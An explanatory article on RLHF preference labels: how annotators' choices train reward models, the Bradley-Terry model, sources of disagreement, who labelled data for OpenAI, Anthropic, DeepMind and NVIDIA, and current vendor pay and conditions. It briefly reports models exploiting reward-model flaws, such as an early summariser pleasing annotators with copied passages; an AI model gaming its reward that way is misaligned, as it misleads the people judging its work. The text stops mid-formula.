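# Who supplies the preference labels in RLHF, and whose preferences they record

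## What is a preference label, and how does it shape a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The person is called an annotator, though sources also use labeler, rater, crowdworker, contractor or AI trainer. Developers gather thousands of these labels and train the chatbot to give answers more like the ones annotators picked.

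RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022 and remains in use as one technique among several. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it within post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Another part of post-training rewards the model for answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem. Preference labels mostly cover qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as tone, length, layout, tact and how to decline a request. Nobody has managed to express these qualities as a formula, and Lambert notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

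### From one choice to a trained chatbot

In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The first answer briskly tells them that they'll be fine, and to practise a few times and stop overthinking it. The second calls the stress a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through, a couple of points to get across, and then rest. Suppose an annotator picks the second, though neither answer contains a mistake. As Lambert stresses, the label "chosen" means that an answer is better than the alternative on the screen. It doesn't mean that the answer is right, or even good, since both answers to a prompt may be poor. In some interfaces, annotators also rate how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers often reduce this rating to a plain win or loss before training on it.

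InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is still the standard example of training with preference labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then compared answers that the model had produced. To save time, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Each ranking was broken down into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. The training set for the comparison stage held about 33,000 prompts.

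OpenAI used those pairs to train a reward model, a language model modified to take in a prompt and an answer and return a single number, the score. Each label raises the score of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. In the last stage, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts for which OpenAI had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limited how much the chatbot could exploit flaws in the scoring.

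So the annotator's choice reaches the nervous speaker by an indirect route. Nobody stores the kinder answer for reuse. The label moves the reward model a little towards whatever distinguishes that answer from its rival, perhaps warmth, perhaps length, and the reward model then carries the lesson over to prompts that no annotator ever read. The effect on behaviour is large. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in about 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with a hundredth of the parameters to full-size GPT-3. (The main judges were the same contractors who had supplied the training labels, which is a reason to read those figures as success at pleasing them.)

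Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It adjusts the chatbot to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

### What the score keeps and what it loses

The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It states that the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

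P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r is the score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all labels.

Suppose 70 of 100 labels favour A over B, and let d be the gap between the reward model's scores, r(A) − r(B). The total loss is −70 ln σ(d) − 30 ln(1 − σ(d)), which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so only the gap has meaning, and OpenAI fixed the zero point by convention. Developers rarely have 100 labels for one pair. In the InstructGPT project, most pairs got only one contractor's label because of cost, so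 the reward model has to infer a figure like 70% from many similar pairs.

Nobody can tell what the annotators were like from a gap of 0.85. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options determine the annotators' average preference and nothing else about their disagreement. Its formulas give the following figures for three very different pools of annotators.

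| The annotators | Labels for A | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly to A and picks it seven times in ten | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| Two camps: 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and guess | 70% | 42% | 30% |

A developer who never asks anyone twice couldn't tell the three pools apart, but they call for different chatbots. If everyone leans towards the warm answer, the chatbot should probably give it. If three users in ten firmly want the brisk one, it might do better to adapt to the person or ask. The remedies in the proof are to show some pairs to the same annotator twice and to let annotators decline to choose. However, the proof assumes that a second answer is independent of the first, which is doubtful when the annotator remembers the question, and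 the paper's experiments use only synthetic data.

Training on pooled labels also loses the strength of people's preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks answers by their average share of wins against the alternatives, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. A slight preference therefore counts as much as a strong one. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they depend on. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) similarly finds that choices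 alone cannot identify the average preference of a mixed, anonymous pool of annotators. It proposes also recording how long each annotator took to choose, but this method relies on a particular theory of how people make decisions.

Preferences also may not fit on a single scale. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison, and no three numbers can reproduce that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the violations of the Bradley-Terry assumption.

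*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on two datasets in which several people had labelled every pair. The models gave similar gaps to pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which they agreed, even though a 50–50 split implies a gap of zero. Part of the explanation may be that developers commonly take a majority vote before training, which gives a 3–1 vote the same label as a 4–0 vote. But the problem persisted when Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual label.

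### The choices behind a label

Someone has to decide how to collect the labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosopher's analysis of the practice, Coyne (2026) sorts the decisions into four: who annotates, what the developer tells the annotators, how their work is checked, and how the developer combines their judgements when they differ.

Guidelines, the written instructions on how annotators should judge, answer the second question. Lambert reports that when a vendor recruits and manages the annotators, the vendor and the developer agree on the guidelines in long documents full of corner cases and priorities. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test that favoured people good at spotting harmful text, gave annotators detailed guidelines and a shared chat room for questions, and compared candidates' labels with the researchers' own. The fourth question hardly arose, because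 most pairs had only one label.

Coyne argues that who should annotate, and when the developer may overrule them, depends on the annotators' role. If they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for, they should be people who judge as the developer would, and the developer may overrule them freely. If they supply evidence on a matter of fact, expertise matters. If they speak for a population, the developer needs a representative sample of it and should not discard answers for being unusual. Published projects seldom make clear which role they intend, and this matters a good deal when judging how well annotators agree.

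### Why nobody should expect full agreement

The agreement rate is how often two people, or an annotator and a researcher, choose the same answer. With two options, guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues report about 73% among the contractors who produced their training data, and about 77% among a second group who had not taken the screening test. They also cite 73% for researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16.

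People do not always repeat their own preference judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the sample is tiny and a move to "about the same" counted as a change, but it is believable that weaker preferences change more often.

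Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets and found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these disagreements and traced most of them to taste or vague prompts. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators split over which answer was better. When told to act as a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one model described itself as robust and scalable while the other printed a command prompt and waited, and both are fair readings of the request. Errors in the answers, which some annotators miss or forgive, contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

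A more basic problem is that an annotator may have no preference to record. Someone with no view on hot-pot recipes, for example, still has to choose an answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions in the standard pipeline: that each person has a preference between the two answers, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when people differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that judgements vary with instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design.

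A high agreement rate is therefore a good sign only under some of Coyne's readings. If annotators are applying the developer's standard or reporting facts, agreement suggests that they are converging on an answer. But a rate near 100% would be a warning sign if they are supposed to represent a divided public, because the developer may have picked people who think alike or given them instructions that suppressed their differences.

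### Four groups under one phrase

Ouyang and colleagues were careful to distinguish between the different people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. Developers and journalists often group these people together when they say that a model trained this way follows "human preferences".

Annotators make the choices, as paid work, for an employer whose approval they need. Developers choose the annotators, write the guidelines and settle the hard cases, so a label can record the developer's preference in the annotator's hand. (Some developers now have a model apply written principles in the annotator's place, which is known as AI feedback.)

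Users supplied most of the prompts in the InstructGPT project, but the contractors had to guess from the text alone what each user wanted, without seeing where the prompt came from or what the answer was for. Users also differ in what they want. A company that builds a product on the model may want people to spend as long as possible on it, while those people may want only their answer.

The fourth group is people who don't use the chatbot themselves but are described in generated text or are the subject of decisions made with a model's help. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text especially affects a minority group, the labels of annotators from that group might deserve extra weight. To do that, a developer must first record who the annotators are, and the standard reward model doesn't take that information as input.

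## Who labelled the data in the projects that published details?

Several developers recorded who labelled their data and published at least part of that record. Most of these accounts come from research projects that ran between 2019 and 2022, so they are not a reliable guide to who labels for the same companies today. Writers still cite them, and sometimes claim more than the figures support.

### How OpenAI came to want a trained team

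For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with preference labels on text, OpenAI relied largely on a vendor, Scale AI, to manage the annotators. Scale taught the task to a few workers it trusted and collected examples on which several of them agreed. Workers had to answer quality-control questions, and Scale threw out the labels of those who did badly. It only sometimes checked the work against labels made by the researchers. To measure agreement, 5% of the queries were each answered by five different people. Two annotators agreed 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of the time on a sentiment task. These figures are low, even allowing for the fact that annotators chose among several texts, so guessing would have produced less than 50% agreement.

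The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the earlier model had learned to write summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor. One difference was that the annotators liked summaries that copied passages from the original.

For their own project, Stiennon and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, but this time they dealt closely with the annotators. They gave them detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and monitored how often each side agreed. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. On a subset of them, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly above the researchers' 73% agreement with each other. (The margins of error overlap, so this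 doesn't mean that the annotators understood the researchers better than the researchers understood one another.)

Stiennon and colleagues were unusually frank about why they hired annotators. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", but had limited time to make the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, the annotators' job was to apply the developer's judgement, and hiring a small group that the researchers could talk to was a sensible way to arrange that.

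OpenAI used a similar approach for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (2021) lists 10 contractors from Upwork, who supplied about 25% of the data, and 46 from the vendor Surge AI, who supplied about 75%. The work was difficult, and most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers did about 100 of the comparison tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to every annotator. Annotators agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73%.

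In WebGPT, the five busiest contractors produced around half of the data, which included worked examples of browsing as well as comparisons. If the other 51 people produced the rest, the five contributed, on average, about ten times as much each as the others.

### The InstructGPT contractors

The roughly 40 contractors behind InstructGPT also came from Upwork and Scale AI. But the material was much broader than Reddit posts, and some of the prompts were on controversial or sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also wanted annotators who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. Their screening consisted of four tests:

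- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and answers that might provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. OpenAI compared their marks with the researchers' own.
- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and OpenAI again measured agreement with the researchers.
- **Writing answers.** Candidates replied to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
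- **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI chose labellers using soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. The final choice was subjective, but the researchers made it from anonymised results.

Three of the four tests measured candidates against the researchers' judgement. With its 75% threshold, OpenAI was asking candidates to agree with its researchers about as often as the researchers on the summarisation project had agreed with each other. Some people no doubt fell short because they were careless, but a careful person from a culture with different ideas about what is offensive could have fallen short too, and the scores wouldn't distinguish between them.

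OpenAI used self-assessment to try to recruit a more varied group of labellers. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they couldn't legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognise. This was a reasonable workaround, but a person can know what offends a group without belonging to it, and OpenAI had to rely on the candidates' own accounts of what they knew.

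Information about the contractors' backgrounds comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. Among those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The percentages fit 18 answers, which means four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a degree, including seven with a master's.

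These figures are weak evidence about the whole team. Eight of the 18 people who gave a nationality were Filipino or Bangladeshi. If the team had exactly 40 members, the true share could be anywhere from 20% (if none of the others were) to 75% (if all of them were). Neither extreme is likely, but people who answer a voluntary survey may well differ from those who ignore it.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI's annotators "are predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals" and, citing another paper, put the share at 50% of all crowdworkers. The original table gives 44%, and covers only the people who replied in one project that OpenAI had finished by early 2022.

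Ouyang and colleagues describe the contractors as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, but this may be imprecise. Ten of the 19 respondents chose "Southeast Asian" as an ethnicity, but the published table has no row for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshis may have picked the nearest option.

At least 96% of the project's prompts were in English. OpenAI generally told annotators to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge, though some used a translation service to assess simple prompts in languages they didn't speak.

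### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, which later released the chatbot Claude, first recruited labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company invited workers who lived in the US and held the site's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a good record. Each worker chatted with a model about a subject of their choice. At every turn the model offered two answers, and the worker picked the more helpful one or, when the task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

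Anthropic's researchers assessed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who together produced about 80% of the data at that stage, and judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well became "select" workers, who joined a group chat with the researchers and stayed with the project. Anthropic also hired people through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

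The paper's appendix describes a select group of around 30 workers, about half from each platform, who regularly received high-priority tasks. A wider group of MTurk workers worked less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful answers. The paper gives two 80% figures that are easy to confuse. The 20 people who produced 80% of the data were the busiest workers when Anthropic was deciding whom to keep. Bai and colleagues also report that about 80% of their datasets came from MTurk as a whole, which had far more than 20 workers.

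Bai and colleagues chose annotators by their writing because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions would also judge the answers better, and because writing was easier to check. They also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but people who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the choice between two answers was harder. This is a good reason not to pick annotators by agreement alone, since doing so can penalise the people who ask the most demanding questions.

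The guess about good writers is less well supported. Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. They suspected that the sample was unfavourable. They had also largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so some disagreement was to be expected. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks, but the crowd was not very large, since about 20 people did most of the work.

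Anthropic's survey of its annotators is more informative than OpenAI's, at least for the select workers. Twenty-eight of the 30 or so select workers replied, along with 115 people from the wider group. The table compares the respondents.

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT (19 replies) | Anthropic, select workers (28 replies) | Anthropic, wider group (115 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
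| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 45 or older | 16% | 11% | 39% |
| With a degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |

One person in the select group accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so small differences mean nothing, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. Within a few months of each other, two companies published assistants trained on "human preferences". Both groups of labellers were well educated, but one consisted mostly of young graduates from outside the US, while many in the other were white Americans in early middle age or older. (Bai and colleagues state a US requirement for the MTurk workers, which may not have applied to those from Upwork.)

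Neither table covers annotators' political views, religion or income, which are probably more relevant than age or gender to questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion or taxes.

### A bigger pool, and a simpler task

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put more of its effort into the labelling task. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow on two kinds of label. In one task, participants picked the best of several possible replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then reported whether it had. Each of the 23 rules was short enough to understand without reading the rest. Participants took an interactive tutorial and answered comprehension questions.

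To get consistent labels, OpenAI taught a team to weigh many considerations as its researchers did, whereas DeepMind asked about some of the considerations separately. Glaese and colleagues report that people still disagreed over whether Sparrow had broken a rule, partly because some requirements were ambiguous and partly because participants often lacked the knowledge to check a claim against its source.

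The chipmaker NVIDIA used the most annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, labelled by over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI recruited the annotators for general, scientific and programming prompts, and a company called Translated recruited those for languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. Three to five people independently judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice.

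The annotators came from 77 countries but were unevenly spread across them. General prompts make up 46% of the dataset, and 85% of the annotators for that part were in the US, the UK or Canada. The programming group was more mixed, with 25% in the US, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. China had the largest share of the multilingual group, at 13%. Annotators from most of the 77 countries therefore had little or no say in which answers to everyday questions in English were judged good.

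Filtering also removes most of the pool's disagreements before training. Annotators marked each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three marks closest to each other and averaged them. If even those three differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair because they considered it too subjective or thought somebody had missed something important. If five people give −2, −1, −1, 2 and 3, the filter keeps the first three marks. The dataset then records that the first answer is slightly better and omits the marks of the two people who clearly preferred the second.

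Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect). They credit this partly to strict recruitment and partly to the filter. The score is a fair measure of how clean the dataset is, but we can't conclude from it that 6,400 people from 77 countries want the same thing.

Open Assistant, a multilingual dataset from 2023, relied on volunteers for its labels. Wang and colleagues rate its quality as poor, along with that of Anthropic's 2022 data, and blame limited quality controls and the weak models that wrote the answers. They were presenting a rival dataset, so their verdict isn't neutral, but labels can only be as informative as the answers people choose between.

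The following table sets the pools side by side.

| Project | Developer and year | Annotators | Selection, checks and labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | OpenAI, 2019 | Workers managed by Scale AI | Quality-control questions; five people answered 5% of queries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | OpenAI, 2020 | Recruits from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Training, feedback and monitoring of agreement with researchers |
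| *WebGPT* | OpenAI, 2021 | 10 people from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI | About 100 comparison tasks that researchers and all annotators completed |
| Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI, 2022 | About 40 people from Upwork and Scale AI, mostly in the US or Southeast Asia | Four screening tests; usually one label per comparison |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic, 2022 | About 30 select workers from MTurk and Upwork, plus a wider MTurk group; MTurk workers in the US | Spot-checks of writing; the person in the conversation chose the answer |
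| Glaese and colleagues | DeepMind, 2022 | Paid participants | Tutorial and comprehension checks |
| Wang and colleagues | NVIDIA, 2025 | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through Scale AI and Translated | Entry requirements for specialist work; three to five labels per comparison |

### Why developers kept the pools small

Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the team small mainly to make communication easier. An annotator can ask about an odd case in the chat room, a researcher can answer quickly, and everyone else sees the reply. OpenAI's instructions also changed during the project, and it is much easier to keep 40 people up to date than 4,000. In the survey, respondents said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were, but these were 19 volunteers replying to their employer, which may have made them less critical.

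In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, annotators and researchers had different ideas of quality. HelpSteer3 suggests that a large pool of annotators can also introduce differences unrelated to the public's tastes. Annotators from Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from Translated more often called the two nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger verdicts. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

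Five opinions on one pair cost about as much as one opinion on each of five pairs, which explains why most InstructGPT comparisons got a single label. Cost doesn't explain why the same 40 people had to supply those labels, because a thousand labels should cost roughly the same from ten people as from a hundred, apart from the expense of screening and training the additional people. That expense is real when training is as intensive as OpenAI's, but it results from the decision to train people closely, so it can't independently justify that decision.

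The last reason is quality. Anthropic tried opening its tasks to the general and international MTurk population and found that the data was considerably worse, though Bai and colleagues say they relied on spot-checks and did not study this systematically. The wider population included people outside the US and people without the Masters qualification, and either difference could explain the drop in quality. If the spot-checks assessed workers' writing, as they did elsewhere in the project, they may also have counted against people who write awkward English but can tell a good answer from a bad one. The experience gave the team a good reason to stay with workers it trusted, but it is weak evidence that a broad pool must give worse labels, particularly now that HelpSteer3 has combined thousands of annotators with entry requirements and repeated labels.

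Some of the concentration was unplanned. Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task and could pay Upwork workers by the hour. Among the select workers, the two groups were of similar size, but those from MTurk worked faster, took on more tasks and usually produced 80–85% of a week's comparisons. On average, each of them supplied about four to six times as many labels as each Upwork worker. Standard training gives every label the same weight, so the workers with the most time to spare and the strongest incentive to work quickly had the most influence on the model.

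## Who supplies the labels now?

Developers now get preference labels from people they hire through vendors, from the users of their chatbots, and from other models. None of the companies behind the leading chatbots appears to have described its current annotators in as much detail as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Most of what outsiders know about these annotators comes from vendors' advertising, leaked documents, lawsuits, and workers who talked to reporters. Vendors flatter their workforce in advertising, and workers with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters, so neither source gives a representative picture.

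### The vendors and their numbers

Scale AI, which supplied some of the InstructGPT contractors, began with a large workforce that labelled text and images for earlier systems. It gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). But OpenAI came to rely more on newer vendors such as Mercor.

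Mercor started in 2023 as a jobs site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers asked it for professionals so often that it changed its business, according to an article by The Verge and New York Magazine quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) groups Mercor with Scale, Surge AI and Turing as companies that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to work on AI models.

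The vendors advertise large workforces. Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists. Mercor's usual figure is 30,000, but sources define it differently. In the article that beSpacific quotes, it is the number of professionals who work on the platform each week. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives it as the number of people Mercor pays by the hour, while a Wall Street Journal article in Mint reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors during 2025. These figures aren't interchangeable, because a company with high turnover could hire that many people in a year and have far fewer working in any one week. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor also claims more than five million experts in its network.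 If 30,000 of them work in a given week, that is about one in 170.

Mercor says it accepts 1–2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Applicants to the big platforms first have a video interview with an AI avatar, which analyses how they speak as well as what they know. OpenAI's 2022 screening favoured people who agreed with its researchers. The avatar interview may instead favour people who speak fluently and confidently on camera, whose preferences are no better a guide to what the public wants from a chatbot.

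### Who does the work, and for how much?

Advertised pay depends heavily on profession and country. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, offers US doctors up to $180 an hour to evaluate answers, compared with up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) takes these figures from an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing platform workers. Mint found rates at Mercor of up to $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

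Most of these are maximum rates from advertisements, and the work can end or its pay can fall. Musen, a Mercor project, had more than 5,000 people at its peak. When it ended, Mercor offered contractors a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before, Business Insider reported. Outlier's terms allow it to close an account without notice and for any reason. Annotators on these terms have a strong incentive to choose the response they think the client wants.

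*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes worse pay and conditions for US data workers than the advertisements do. For the report, AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks. A quarter relied on public assistance. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay when there were none. At the median pay and hours, someone who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 an hour overall.

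There is no register of US data workers from which to draw a random sample, and people who answer a union's survey may be worse off or angrier than those who ignore it. The study also covers data work in general, including rating search results. It is good evidence that badly paid data workers are easy to find in the US, but it doesn't show the average pay or background of the people who label chatbot answers.

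A degree doesn't guarantee the higher rates. Thousands of people rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, according to a Guardian article that Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. GlobalLogic dismissed over 200 of its raters in 2025. Deccan Herald's *Over 200 Google staff who worked to improve AI system got fired* says they had advanced degrees and experience in teaching, writing or research, and that they complained of low pay and tight deadlines.

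The vendors' advertisements and the workers' accounts both suggest well-educated workers who don't have enough other work. Mint interviewed a laid-off motoring journalist of 61, a video editor of 30, an academic looking for a job and a lawyer filling the slow months in her own practice. These people know more about their fields than most of the chatbot's users do. They may also differ from those users in age, politics or patience with long answers, but the advertisements give no information about that.

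Hiring specialists makes sense when the label is meant as evidence on a matter of fact, one of the roles Coyne describes. Cardiologists on Outlier design difficult heart cases, check a model's reports and rank its answers. Few other people could do this safely. But a doctor's rankings reflect her taste as well as her medical judgement. If she picks the shorter of two accurate answers, the reward model learns from that too, although she has no special authority on how much a worried patient wants to read.

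Vendors also influence which countries annotators come from. Remotasks, another Scale platform, closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Scale attributed the closures to stronger security protocols. Decisions like this can change who is in an annotator pool even if the developer buying the labels never asked for a change.

### From picking a winner to writing the criteria

Many specialists now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* recounts the experience of Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project. Hundreds of people there were inventing prompts, writing an ideal answer to each and drawing up a detailed checklist of what made it ideal.

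The article that beSpacific quotes attributes the change to the failings of chatbots trained on people's grades, which sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception because a computer can run code and check whether it works. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

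Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to their landlord about a broken boiler, and a housing lawyer writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the landlord's duty to repair correctly | 5 |
| Sets a deadline for the repair | 3 |
| Keeps a polite tone | 2 |
| Cites a law that doesn't exist | −6 |

One letter states the duty correctly and is polite, but sets no deadline, so it earns 7 points out of 10. Another does all three things but also cites a law that doesn't exist, so it earns 4. Training then pushes the chatbot towards letters like the first. The chatbot may write far too many letters for the lawyer to mark, so a judge model usually checks them against the list.

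Writing the rubric gives the lawyer more influence than an annotator who picks a winner. The annotator settles one comparison, while the rubric settles every comparison between answers to that prompt, including answers the chatbot hasn't written yet. A rubric also records why one answer won, which a preference label doesn't. But the lawyer had to decide that politeness is worth two points and a deadline is worth three. Another lawyer might reverse those values, and if only one person writes the rubric, nobody will see the disagreement.

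Ordinary comparisons and ratings continue alongside this work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an Outlier worker in India whose task was to compare two answers. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating answers to real ChatGPT prompts, according to Cox's (2026) 404 Media investigation, *Inside 'Project Lily'*. The contractors summarise what the user was trying to do, then criticise several answers and rate each from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. When two answers to the same prompt get different ratings, the ratings yield a preference label.

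### How many people stand behind one dataset?

OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. That is about 250 times the size of the InstructGPT team. But the size of a workforce is a poor guide to the size of an annotator pool, which here means the group of people whose labels enter one training dataset.

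People on AI training projects do different jobs. Business Insider (2026) describes Project Stagecraft, in which freelancers hired through the vendor Handshake AI earn at least $50 an hour to write materials about their own occupations, from animal husbandry to commercial flying.

| Project | People | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lily, for OpenAI | Hundreds | Ratings and critiques of answers to real prompts |
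| Project Stagecraft, for OpenAI | About 3,000–4,000 | Personas and tasks that reflect real work |
| Katya's project at Mercor | Hundreds | Prompts, ideal answers and rubrics |
| Google's work at GlobalLogic | Thousands | Ratings and moderation of AI output |

Only the first and last rows clearly involve judging a model's answers, and a company may use ratings to measure a product without training on them. Specialisation divides the workforce further, since a pilot and a livestock farmer on the same project have little reason to judge the same prompts.

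Many people also do very little of the work, though they would still count towards a vendor's total. A contractor whom Bianet calls Victoria was billing 20 hours a week on a project for a leading AI company when its workforce tripled. She then spent her time refreshing the screen, hoping for an unclaimed task, and billed three hours in her last two weeks. The worker in India worked about five hours a day for around three days.

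A better measure would take account of how much each person contributed. If pᵢ is the share of labels that person i supplied, the effective number of annotators is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

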